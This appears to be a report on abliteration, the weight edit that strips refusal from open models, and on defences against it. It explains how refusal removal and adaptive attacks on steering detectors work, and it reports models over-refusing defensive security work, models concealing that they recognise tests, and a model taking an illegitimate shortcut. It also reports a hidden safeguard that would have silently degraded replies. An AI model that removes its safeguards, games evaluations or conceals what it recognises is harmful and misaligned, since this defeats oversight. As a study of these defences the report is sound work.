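Arditi and colleagues' finding about the refusal direction spread beyond research because the change they made to activations can also be made to the weights, the model's stored numbers. In a simpler case, if part of a model multiplies a number by 3 and someone halves the result every time, replacing the stored 3 with 1.5 gives the same answer without the extra step. Erasing a direction is more complicated, but it is also a fixed linear operation, so it can be built into the weights.

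Editing a model's weights produces an ordinary model file, which anyone can copy, compress to fit a laptop or train further. Edited weights are less flexible than a steering vector, which an operator can turn down or apply to only some conversations. The edit applies to everyone who uses the file until someone edits the weights again.

Free software now automates the edit. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR report, describes a program that takes almost no expertise to use and can finish in minutes. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading lab.

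The inventor of a newer editing method claims that the older one, which erases a direction, increasingly fails on recent models. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this on five pairs of older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, using 972 harmful requests. After the older kind of edit, the newer model in a pair refused from 1 percentage point less to 37 points more than its predecessor. After the newer kind, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. Some recent models therefore resist editing, but a later release date doesn't reliably predict resistance. Young also spent the same limited effort on each model, so someone who kept trying might remove more of the refusals.

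### The number of abliterated models

NPR reports that Hugging Face hosted about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 in May 2026. Two later counts use broader definitions. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a July total based on the tags that uploaders choose. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* gives a September total from Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that counters terrorist activity online.

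| Date | Total on Hugging Face | What the total covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 600 | Abliterated models | WXXI News |
| May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models | WXXI News |
| July 2026 | More than 6,500 | Models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" | Stokel-Walker |
| Late September 2026 | More than 29,000 | Repositories that advertise models as uncensored or without safeguards | CBS News |

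The "uncensored" count in the last row also includes models that people altered by fine-tuning, and one model can appear in several repositories when different people upload compressed copies. The row therefore doesn't show that the number quadrupled in two months. The tenfold rise from 2024 to May 2026 is a better guide to growth, because both figures come from one report and describe the same kind of model.

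The developer of one popular editing program told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. These are the developer's own figures, and downloads are a poor measure of use. One person or automated system can download the same file many times, and many people who download a model never use it.

Tech Against Terrorism found that edited versions usually appear less than three days after a popular model is released, and that one appeared within a day of an Alibaba model's release.

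### What the edited models will answer

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice tried the technique. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Irish Times reprint of the investigation, reports that the Financial Times removed the safeguards from a Meta model in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. Altered versions of open models, including one of Google's, answered requests involving biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. This is good evidence that people outside the field can remove refusal. The article does not assess whether the answers were accurate enough to be useful.

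Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said that it evaluates its open models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it holds back any model that poses a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient safeguards. Neither developer disputed that users can remove the safeguards, so a check before release helps only if it covers what the model can do without its refusals. GitHub, which hosts the editing software, said that it bans material that directly supports attacks but permits code with educational value, even if someone could use it to develop malware.

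Results were much the same in larger tests. *One Pass to Break Them All* (Orr, 2026), Alice's own report, tested five models on 110 harmful requests each. The models complied with 5.8% of requests before the edit and 98.0% (539 of 550) after it. Alice sells protection against such risks, but Tech Against Terrorism separately reached similar results. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), by its director, describes the group's pilot study, in which two models without safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests. In a later test of more than 130 models, Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 for safety and its abliterated version scored about 3.

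People who upload these models often publish their own refusal rates, which are less reliable. One uploader claims that an edited version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Software that counts refusal phrases can miss other kinds of refusal. Young cites an unreviewed case in which such software counted three to five refusals per 100 requests, while another language model counted more than 33. In Young's own tests, the two methods agreed on average but typically differed by 7 percentage points for any one model.

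Unedited models sometimes give dangerous answers too. In the pilot study, changing the stated reason for a request from an explicit wish to cause harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Nine of the 27 models gave accurate, usable instructions on weapons, and at least seven of those nine had their safeguards in place, since only two of the 27 were edited versions. Someone with a harmful purpose may therefore get what they want from an ordinary model by lying about their reason. With an abliterated model, they don't need to lie and can get an answer more reliably.

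### Agents and harmful tasks

A model that answers a dangerous question leaves the person who asked to do the work. An AI agent can do some of that work, because software lets it search, send messages or run programs. In *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*, Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing refusal carries over to agents, using four open-weight model families with different internal designs. Although the title mentions steering, they describe their method as a change to the weights.

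The change reduced the models' refusals on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, from between 29% and 85% of tasks to between 0% and 3%. The altered GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, completed as much as 73% of the harmful work. The models largely kept their scores for general knowledge and for using software tools, as well as their knowledge of hazardous procedures.

Some of these models refused few tasks even before the edit. A model that refuses only 29% of tasks has little refusal for the edit to remove. *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (2024) described the same weakness two years earlier. On a small set of 28 harmful and 24 harmless tasks, unmodified Llama 3.1 models carried out most of the harmful ones as agents, even though they refused to give advice about the same things in a chat. The instructions in that experiment also encouraged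 the models to disregard their rules, so the unmodified models may have complied more often than they normally would.

After the edit, three of the four model families in the 2026 study still resisted indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. A model's refusal of its user's requests therefore seems to be at least partly separate from its resistance to instructions injected by an attacker. The fourth family lost this resistance, so a person who runs an edited agent from that family may also be easier to attack.

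The edit does not give a model new skills. Young cites an experiment in which the edit raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. The danger from an abliterated model therefore depends mostly on how capable the original was. To measure compliance and capability separately, *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) uses 30 tasks in which original and altered models have to inspect code, use tools and produce evidence of a flaw, none of which a single question and answer would test.

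The edit can also change behaviour unrelated to refusal. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) examined 21,600 decisions about whether something would go up or down in the coming week, a task with nothing to refuse. The abliterated models made more optimistic decisions. A user who chose such a model for its frankness could get worse advice without noticing.

GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in August 2026, caused such concern because of its capability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model built a complete working attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders, succeeded 56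 times. An abliterated GLM-5.3 kept most of its normal abilities.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu and sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger of open ones. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 highly for cyber capability. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's original safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Better refusal training would have given a model like this some protection against casual misuse, but not against someone willing to edit the weights.

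### A company that sells access

Few people own computers that can run a model of GLM-5.3's size. In September 2026, a start-up in Palo Alto began selling access to an abliterated version through a web browser and a programming interface, so users don't need such a computer. The company's marketing promises AI that "doesn't say no", according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. A spokesperson said the models still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. The company also says the edit changes only refusal, which is hard to reconcile with Fafuła's results.

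The company's co-founder defends the service by saying it lets security teams imitate attackers and so "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. There is good evidence that ordinary models hinder such teams. Scale Labs' *Defensive Refusal Bias* analysed 2,390 examples from a US student network-defence competition. Models refused defensive requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure. Models refused more often when told that the user had authorisation.

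When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, advanced closed models refused to help the staff investigate because they misclassified the investigation as an attack, so the staff turned to Chinese open-weight models. This episode supports having open models that refuse less, but it is weaker support for abliteration, since an open model may help without any edit.

Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert and critic of the start-up, compares abliterated models to sociopaths and expects people to use them for harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations finds it alarming that a US company can sell dangerous capabilities without regulation. Some security companies value abliterated models for testing their defences, while others would rather fine-tune an existing model.

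Much of this dispute is about who may buy access. Defenders' frustration is a reason to give them models that refuse less, but they don't need those models to be available to strangers. The start-up lets customers add their own filters and is working on preventing violence, but it had no robust identity checks at launch. Anthropic instead limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it. Selective access also has a drawback, because an AI company then decides which defenders deserve help and may leave out a student or a small firm.

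### Evidence of misuse

Published reports contain many signs of interest in using abliterated models for harmful purposes, but no confirmed attack involving one. NPR found accounts on X whose owners said they had used the models to make pornography. On a cybercrime forum, one user recommended an editing program to another who wanted help with scam calls. Someone in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, but nobody has shown that this led to anything. The evidence in all three cases is people's own statements.

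Tech Against Terrorism looked for use by terrorists and extremist groups and found one extremist chatbot. It also keeps a list of more than 30 plots and attacks, linked to over 70 deaths, in which someone used AI as an assistant. The list covers AI tools in general, and Hadley doesn't attribute any case to an abliterated model.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance. A chatbot company can search its logs after a crime, but a model on a private laptop leaves no records with its developer. Investigators would have to seize the computer and work out which model the owner had used. Hadley also points out that prosecutions come months or years after the conduct, while most abliterated models are recent.

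The numbers of models and downloads can't fill this gap, because they don't show why people use edited models, and one competent attacker could do more harm than a hundred thousand curious users. Researchers need edited models to study refusal, security staff use them to test defences, and Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, suggests that police could use them to simulate attacks. Other people dislike being refused. Without a survey of users, nobody can say how large each group is.

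Removing the abliterated models would not end the same behaviour, because fine-tuning can also suppress refusal. Hadley cites a study in which fine-tuning reduced a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to around 1% for less than $200. According to the counterterrorism centre, abliterated models now outnumber those altered by other methods on Hugging Face. This suggests that targeting refusal directions made it more convenient to suppress refusal, although fine-tuning was already cheap.

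### Why closed models are less exposed

Abliteration requires access to the weights, which the developers of closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT keep on their own servers. These developers can also watch for abuse, filter the output, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once a developer has published the weights, it can do none of this with copies that people have already downloaded.

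This advantage concerns what outsiders can change. Closed models don't necessarily refuse better than unedited open ones, and the two scored about the same in Tech Against Terrorism's larger test. Jailbreak prompts can also work on closed models, and customers have limited influence over the weights if the provider offers fine-tuning. Hadley cites a 2023 study that used a provider's paid fine-tuning service to remove a commercial model's safety behaviour for a few dollars.

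Providers could create a similar risk by letting customers steer activations, but few still offer such controls. Korznikov and colleagues used the brand identity feature to show that withholding harmful features did not make Goodfire's now-withdrawn interface safe. Any provider that reintroduced such controls would have to remove the obviously dangerous ones and test the ordinary ones for their effect on refusal.

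### Proposals for altered models

In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models by the counterterrorism centre, a research group with support from the Department of Homeland Security. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, called the easy availability of the software frightening. An executive order of June 2 directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release and a classified process for measuring their cyber capabilities. Gizmodo reports that the resulting framework exempts open models and that no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards.

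Hadley wants developers to try to remove their own safeguards before they publish a model's weights, and to disclose the results. If the safeguards come off and the model is highly capable, Hadley suggests a restricted release or none. Developers would then make the decision while they can still reverse it. The proposal would also penalise nearly every capable open model until someone finds a training method that resists edits that remove safeguards.

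Tech Against Terrorism proposes a ban on stripped models in public repositories. Hugging Face already prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, and in October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised offensive cyber use. Other models with similar descriptions stayed up, including some from the same uploader, and the company didn't tell Stokel-Walker why it had treated them differently. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face said that some of Tech Against Terrorism's recommendations were incompatible with open research, and that people should not equate "abliterated" with "harmful".

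A ban would affect casual users most. Anyone could still download the original model and edit it, and the developer of one editing program is preparing to keep the program available if hosts take the edited models down. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could edit models themselves, but considers that different from unrestricted mass distribution. For the largest models, intervening with the companies that rent out computing power may be more effective, because most people can't run these models at home. Hadley proposes that such companies check customers who run stripped models at scale, though a service in a permissive country could ignore the rule.

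Organisations choose open models for reasons unrelated to these edited versions. The models cost little, and organisations can keep private data on their own machines and avoid depending on a foreign company. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that even GLM-5.3 can help defenders secure their systems. The developer of the editing program argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will entrench their power. Andy Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about it. Hadley also supports open weights, and regards the ability to remove safeguards as an engineering fault that developers should measure. As of July 2026, Hadley knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published such a measurement.

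## Tests of defences that use or guard activations

A company that runs its own model can read the activations on every request and change them before the reply begins. A developer who has published a model's weights can do neither, so any protection must already be built into the weights. The two situations need different defences, and evidence that a defence works in one is little evidence that it works in the other.

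### Steering only the suspicious requests

Adding a refusal vector to every conversation makes a model refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. Conditional steering avoids much of this with a check. Software measures how closely the model's activations match a stored direction for harmful requests, and adds the refusal vector only if the match is close enough. In simplified form,

$$\tilde{h} = h + g\,m\,v, \qquad g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(h, c) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

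where $v$ is the refusal vector, $m$ its strength, $c$ the direction for harmful requests and $\theta$ the threshold. Zou and colleagues' amplified harmfulness readings were an earlier version of the idea, without a threshold.

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) describes a test on seven models with 500 harmless and 450 harmful requests, all new to the models. With conditional steering, every model refused more of the harmful requests and about as many of the harmless ones as before. Applying the refusal vector without the condition increased refusals of both. Whether the method protects anyone depends on who sets the condition, because it can be reversed so that the steering makes a model refuse harmless requests and doesn't affect its responses to harmful ones.

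An attacker's natural target is the check. If it catches a share $q$ of attacks, and attacks succeed at a rate $R_0$ without steering and $R_1$ with it, the overall success rate is

$$R = (1-q)\,R_0 + q\,R_1$$

Suppose a jailbreak works 60% of the time without steering and 1% of the time with it, and steering is applied only when a check detects an attempt. If the check catches 95% of attempts, the jailbreak works about 4% of the time overall. An attacker who finds wordings that the check catches only 75% of the time raises that to about 16%, without making the steering itself any less effective.

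*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found something similar when it tested a defence of this kind on models that replace some or all of the transformer's attention with other mechanisms. Attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time at first and 15.3% when the researchers optimised them against the complete defended system. The increase came entirely from attacks getting past the detector. Two simpler ways of wrapping a request caused sharper failures, even though they didn't adapt to the defence. The true rates may be a little lower, because the automated judge sometimes counted a reply as a successful attack when human raters thought it safe.

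A defence can also learn how much to steer. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) applies a correction that is close to zero for ordinary activations and large for those that resemble a jailbreak. The method learns from simulated activations, so it doesn't need real jailbreaks. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, attack success was 7.1% with fixed attacks and 15.5% when the attacker took the steering into account. *BarrierSteer* (2026) reports a similar rise across four model families and warns against treating near-zero attack success on fixed attacks as absolute robustness. Its method also made models refuse more harmless requests.

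JBShield's developers reported that their activation-based detector held attack success to 0%, even against attackers who adapted to it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) later broke the detector with an attack aimed at it, then rebuilt it. The success rate of fixed attacks, which do not adapt to the defence, is therefore best read as the lowest rate to expect from an attacker.

Steering can also protect AI agents from indirect prompt injection, an attack through hidden instructions that three of the four edited model families resisted. *CounterSteer* (2026) reports that such attacks compromised undefended agents in 10% to 49% of cases, depending on the test, and steered agents in 1% to 9%. The steered agents kept at least 90% of their usefulness. The researchers then let an attacker try 48 wordings per case. The attacker couldn't make the steered agent use the wrong tool, but mildly worded instructions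 could change the details of an action, which could include the recipient of a payment. Defences that fix an agent's sequence of actions in advance have the same weakness. The search covered only 18 cases of each type, so even with no failures, the true failure rate could be 15%.

### Restoring honesty throughout a reply

Refusal matters most at the start of a reply, but a model can also mislead its user partway through, so Herbster and colleagues kept the steering on throughout. In their main experiment, they gave Llama 3.3 70B hidden instructions to conceal a mistake it had supposedly made, such as missing a security hole in a code review. The affected user then asked about the mistake. A second experiment used instructions to be dismissive towards people in distress.

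Herbster and colleagues compared a fixed vector with two methods that act only on tokens whose activations look misaligned. Let $u$ be the honesty direction, scaled to length 1, and $b$ the boundary between honest and dishonest activations. If $h \cdot u$ is below $b$, the first of these methods moves the activation to a set point on the honest side, while the second reflects it across the boundary:

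$$\tilde{h} = h + 2\alpha\,(b - h \cdot u)\,u$$

When $b$ is 3 and $\alpha$ is 1, a token's score of 1 becomes 5, a score of 2.9 becomes 3.1, and a score of 4 does not change. The correction is therefore largest for the activations furthest from honest.

A judge model scored honesty and coherence from 0 to 100. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, where the unsteered model scored 82.2%.

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU |
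|---|---|---|---|
| Honest instructions, no steering | 93 | 95 | |
| Dishonest instructions, no steering | 24 | 94 | |
| Dishonest instructions, fixed vector | 75 | 89 | about 69% |
| Dishonest instructions, moved to a set point | 77 | 87 | 65.8% |
| Dishonest instructions, reflected | 62 | 89 | 78.9% |

The two methods that restored the most honesty also reduced the model's ability the most. Moving activations to a set point did so much damage because many neutral tokens in Llama fall on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the software changed activations on exam questions that needed no correction. Restoring compassion did less damage. Reflection raised the compassion score from 25 to 71, compared with 81 under kind instructions, and MMLU accuracy stayed at 82.1%.

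When the researchers steered only the reply and not the prompt, honesty reached just 38 to 42. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from weakening the bad instructions as the model reads them, which fits the researchers' explanation. The recovery lasted over conversations of five to ten turns, though the fixed vector made the model repeat itself. None of the methods noticeably slowed the model down.

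The same honesty vector also reduced dishonesty that came from fine-tuning rather than a prompt. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice until 40.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Steering with the vector from the original model cut this by only about half, to between 21% and 24%. On a separate benchmark, steering raised honesty under pressure from 46.2% to at least 74.6%, above the original model's 56.3%.

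Another test used a game in which two impostors lie to the rest of the crew. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with the set-point method and to 80% with reflection. Herbster and colleagues attribute the gain to honesty rather than worse play by the impostors, arguing that neither method measurably harms ability. Their own MMLU results contradict this for the set-point method, so the 80% from reflection is the more reliable figure. They leave refusal to future work, and nobody in these experiments tried to find instructions that would defeat the steering.

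### Making examples for safety detectors

Steering can also help defenders without being applied to the model that users talk to. Safety detectors learn from examples of bad replies, and well-behaved models produce few of them. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered open models into writing replies that were toxic, sycophantic, hallucinated or unfaithful to a source text. They replaced the genuine bad examples in a detector's training data with these replies, then tested the detector on genuine replies. For comparison, they trained other detectors on bad replies obtained by prompting.

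The best steered data produced a better detector than prompted data did for three of the four kinds of reply, all except toxicity. Comparing the best results favours steering, though, because it had at least 28 attempts at each kind of reply and prompting had one. Only 41 of the 136 steering configurations beat prompting, including just two of the 28 for hallucination.

Data that showed the bad behaviour most strongly tended to train worse detectors. Strong steering makes replies less coherent and more alike, so the detector sees many copies of the same failure. Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing the strength by the harmonic mean of three scores, for success ($S$), coherence ($C$) and diversity ($D$):

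$$\frac{3}{1/S + 1/C + 1/D}$$

Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25, so a method that produces very toxic but repetitive text still scores low. The harmonic mean was only moderately related to the detector's quality. The researchers planned to publish their code but not the steered replies, since a collection of convincing bad replies could be misused.

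### Steering in audits

A safety test is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside it, but recent models often recognise when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

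Auditors can try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. They compute a direction from contrasting material, such as the same scenario labelled as real or as fiction, and steer against it during the test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and according to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the model then mentioned less often that it was being tested.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* gives the clearest evidence that the method can work. Its researchers trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) during tests but not in normal use. With steering, the model wrote code in tests as it did in normal use. They could check this because they had trained the difference into the model themselves, whereas nobody knows in advance how a commercial model's behaviour differs between tests and normal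 use.

In later audits, Anthropic found that suppressing a model's evaluation awareness had effects that varied by behaviour and by model. Claude Opus 4.6 became modestly more willing to go along with harmful instructions and misuse, and little else changed, according to passages from its system card (the developer's published safety report) quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. That model cooperated more with misuse, with limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on its system card. In Claude Opus 4.7, suppression increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

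These results are hard to interpret. The model may have been behaving well only because it recognised the test, in which case ordinary tests understate the danger. But Anthropic pointed out that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. Someone who asks for something outrageous in an implausible setting is either testing the model or trying to misuse it, and a vector that weakens the model's suspicion of a test could also weaken its suspicion of misuse. The model would then be no more dangerous in normal use than the ordinary tests suggested, because without the vector it would still suspect misuse.

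Steering could also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to tests. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where the model has a chance to blackmail someone. gentic.news reported that vectors with unrelated meanings changed the blackmail rate as much as vectors against test awareness did. The team still thought that Anthropic's experiments probably revealed real gaming of tests, but urged caution about safety claims that rest on steering. As with random vectors and refusal, the experiment may have measured only how easily the model is disturbed, not how it behaves unobserved. A commenter on *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* suggests that subtracting a direction associated with human evaluators also subtracts some of the honest, cooperative character that training has tied to it.

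The vectors may not remove the model's awareness of being tested. Mowshowitz notes that steering Opus 4.6 made it mention tests less often but had less effect on awareness it did not put into words. In the Mythos Preview experiments, awareness and misaligned behaviour tended to rise together across six steering conditions. One would expect the opposite if awareness were restraining misaligned behaviour, but six conditions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

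Results from open models vary too. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering test awareness changed how readily models complied with requests, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered two models and found that suppressing awareness did not raise self-preservation in either. Steering one of them, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, towards awareness lowered its self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%. This model may behave better when it suspects a test, but it apparently suspected very little without steering, so its unsteered score was probably sound.

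*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a November 2026 LessWrong post by cheema, examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read the model's internals, Anthropic's investigators linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of whether test awareness made those choices better or worse.

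A prompt can test this without steering. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the contributor peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1 took it in 57% of attempts without that statement and 53% with it. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. Telling a model that it is being tested may also affect it differently from the model's own suspicion of a test. But the experiment used no vector, so the problem of unrelated vectors does not apply, and the result is consistent with the worrying reading of Anthropic's audits.

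### Training for models that other people will run

Someone who has downloaded a model can switch off any steering the developer recommends. Developers have therefore tried to train models that stay safe when their activations are changed.

Two methods set the pattern. Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, train a model so that its activations on harmful text point away from where they pointed before, while its activations on ordinary text stay the same. A model that starts a harmful answer should then lose the thread. Latent adversarial training exposes the model to bad activations directly. At each step, an algorithm searches for the small disturbance $\delta$ that does most to produce harmful replies, and training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to resist it:

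$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon}\; L_{\theta}(h + \delta)$$

$L$ is high when the model gives harmful replies, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. This limit is also a weakness, because the training does not guarantee protection against larger disturbances. For example, Mishra and colleagues used steering to bypass this defence in a trained model.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, took a different approach and fine-tuned models to write down the intention behind a request before answering it. They used 100 disguised harmful requests and added several hundred harmless ones so that the models would do this for every request, not only suspicious ones. The table shows how often attacks got a reply with the maximum harmfulness score.

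| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | Qwen2.5 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Automated rewording of the request | 88% → 19% | 99% → 22% |
| Optimised prompt, many attempts | 90% → 7% | 99% → 49% |
| Starting the model's reply for it | 41% → 3% | 56% → 3% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful answers | 71% → 0% | 70% → 0% |

The apparent resistance to tampering in the last row comes from a test in which Yeo and colleagues mixed ten safe examples into the harmful fine-tuning data. A company that sells fine-tuning could require such examples, but someone working on a private copy would have no reason to include them. The researchers acknowledge that the defence does not protect against people with full access to the weights. Erasing the refusal direction worked less well than on an ordinary model, apparently because every reply now opens with a statement of intent, which makes the activations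 much the same across replies. A stronger change to the activations still got harmful answers to a large share of requests.

The stronger change did make the answers worse. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, the altered Llama fell from 70.3% to 60.7% in biology and from 51.7% to 45.3% in cybersecurity, whereas an ordinary Llama with its refusal direction erased improved slightly. The two models received different changes, so the loss may only reflect the rougher one. The altered Llama still answered about 60% of the biology questions correctly, so it has not lost much of what an attacker would want.

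Newer work trains models to have similar activations for a plain request and the same request inside a jailbreak. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests whether steering can undo this training. The researchers took the direction in which training had moved the activations, added it to models without this training and subtracted it from the trained ones. Adding it made a Gemma model refuse about 34% of jailbreaks and a GPT-OSS model refuse 53%. Subtracting it from the trained GPT-OSS model produced replies that seemed compliant, but inspection by hand showed that they were not reliably so. The researchers call these results partial replications and think that better vectors might exist, so it is still unclear how much of the training a determined user could reverse.

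### Leaving dangerous material out of training

All of these methods leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and try to control its use. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, which leaves less for anyone to unlock with a vector, a weight edit or a prompt. A steering vector of a few thousand numbers can change which knowledge a model uses, but it can hardly supply a body of knowledge that the model never had.

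The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it published in November 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reported in October that removing material on cyberattacks from the training data had lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The share of the test that it failed therefore doubled. But its predecessor had scored 33%, so general progress added far more hacking skill than the removal took away.

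Hacking skill may be unusually hard to leave out of a model, because much of it consists of reading code closely and noticing mistakes, which any good programming model has to learn. Knowledge that depends on particular facts and procedures should be easier to leave out, but a user who has the missing documents can still put them in the prompt or fine-tune the model on them. Developers also have to test the result carefully, since 14 models kept their cyber knowledge despite attempts to remove it.

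### Access, records and filters

Keeping the weights private prevents strangers from steering a model, and a provider can restrict access further. For the models it released in September 2026, Anthropic combined access for vetted users with classifiers that screen for misuse and sometimes flag legitimate work. Restrictions also shut out people who check the provider's claims. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to the internals so that they too can steer a model to reduce its awareness of being tested. Without that access, governments would have to rely on the developer's own account of the result.

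A provider could also log every vector it applies so that an auditor could reconstruct what users had received. Camargo argues that outsiders should be able to verify the serving software but offers no experiment. An episode from June 2026 shows why such verification matters. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that would make it less useful for some work on frontier AI development. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the methods could include altered prompts and steering vectors, and users would not be told. After strong criticism, Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours, and it now visibly sends such requests to an older model. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the revision.

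Critics knew about the hidden safeguard because Anthropic had described it in the system card. Users who received a weakened reply could not have detected the safeguard themselves, and an internal company log would not have helped them.

Checks on a vector's origin, such as a digital signature from its maker, would guard against an employee or intruder swapping one vector for another. A signature can establish who made the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the vector is safe. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, vectors made for innocent purposes did what their makers intended but also weakened refusal.

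Retesting a model after steering addresses that gap and is supported by much better evidence. Li and colleagues found their large changes in attack success by running the same harmful requests with and without each vector, at three strengths in each direction. Retesting takes little work for a fixed set of vectors. It is also more dependable than trying to make a vector safe by design, since removing the vector's overlap with the refusal direction left most of the damage in place.

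Developers have tested output filters extensively against jailbreaks, with mixed results. Yeo and colleagues found that the classifiers they tried gave limited protection and blocked some harmless requests, while Anthropic has tested its own classifiers against thousands of hours of attempted attacks. These tests used prompts, but a steered model may write harmful text in an unusual style, so a provider that offers steering would need to test its filter on steered replies as well. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave the filter out.
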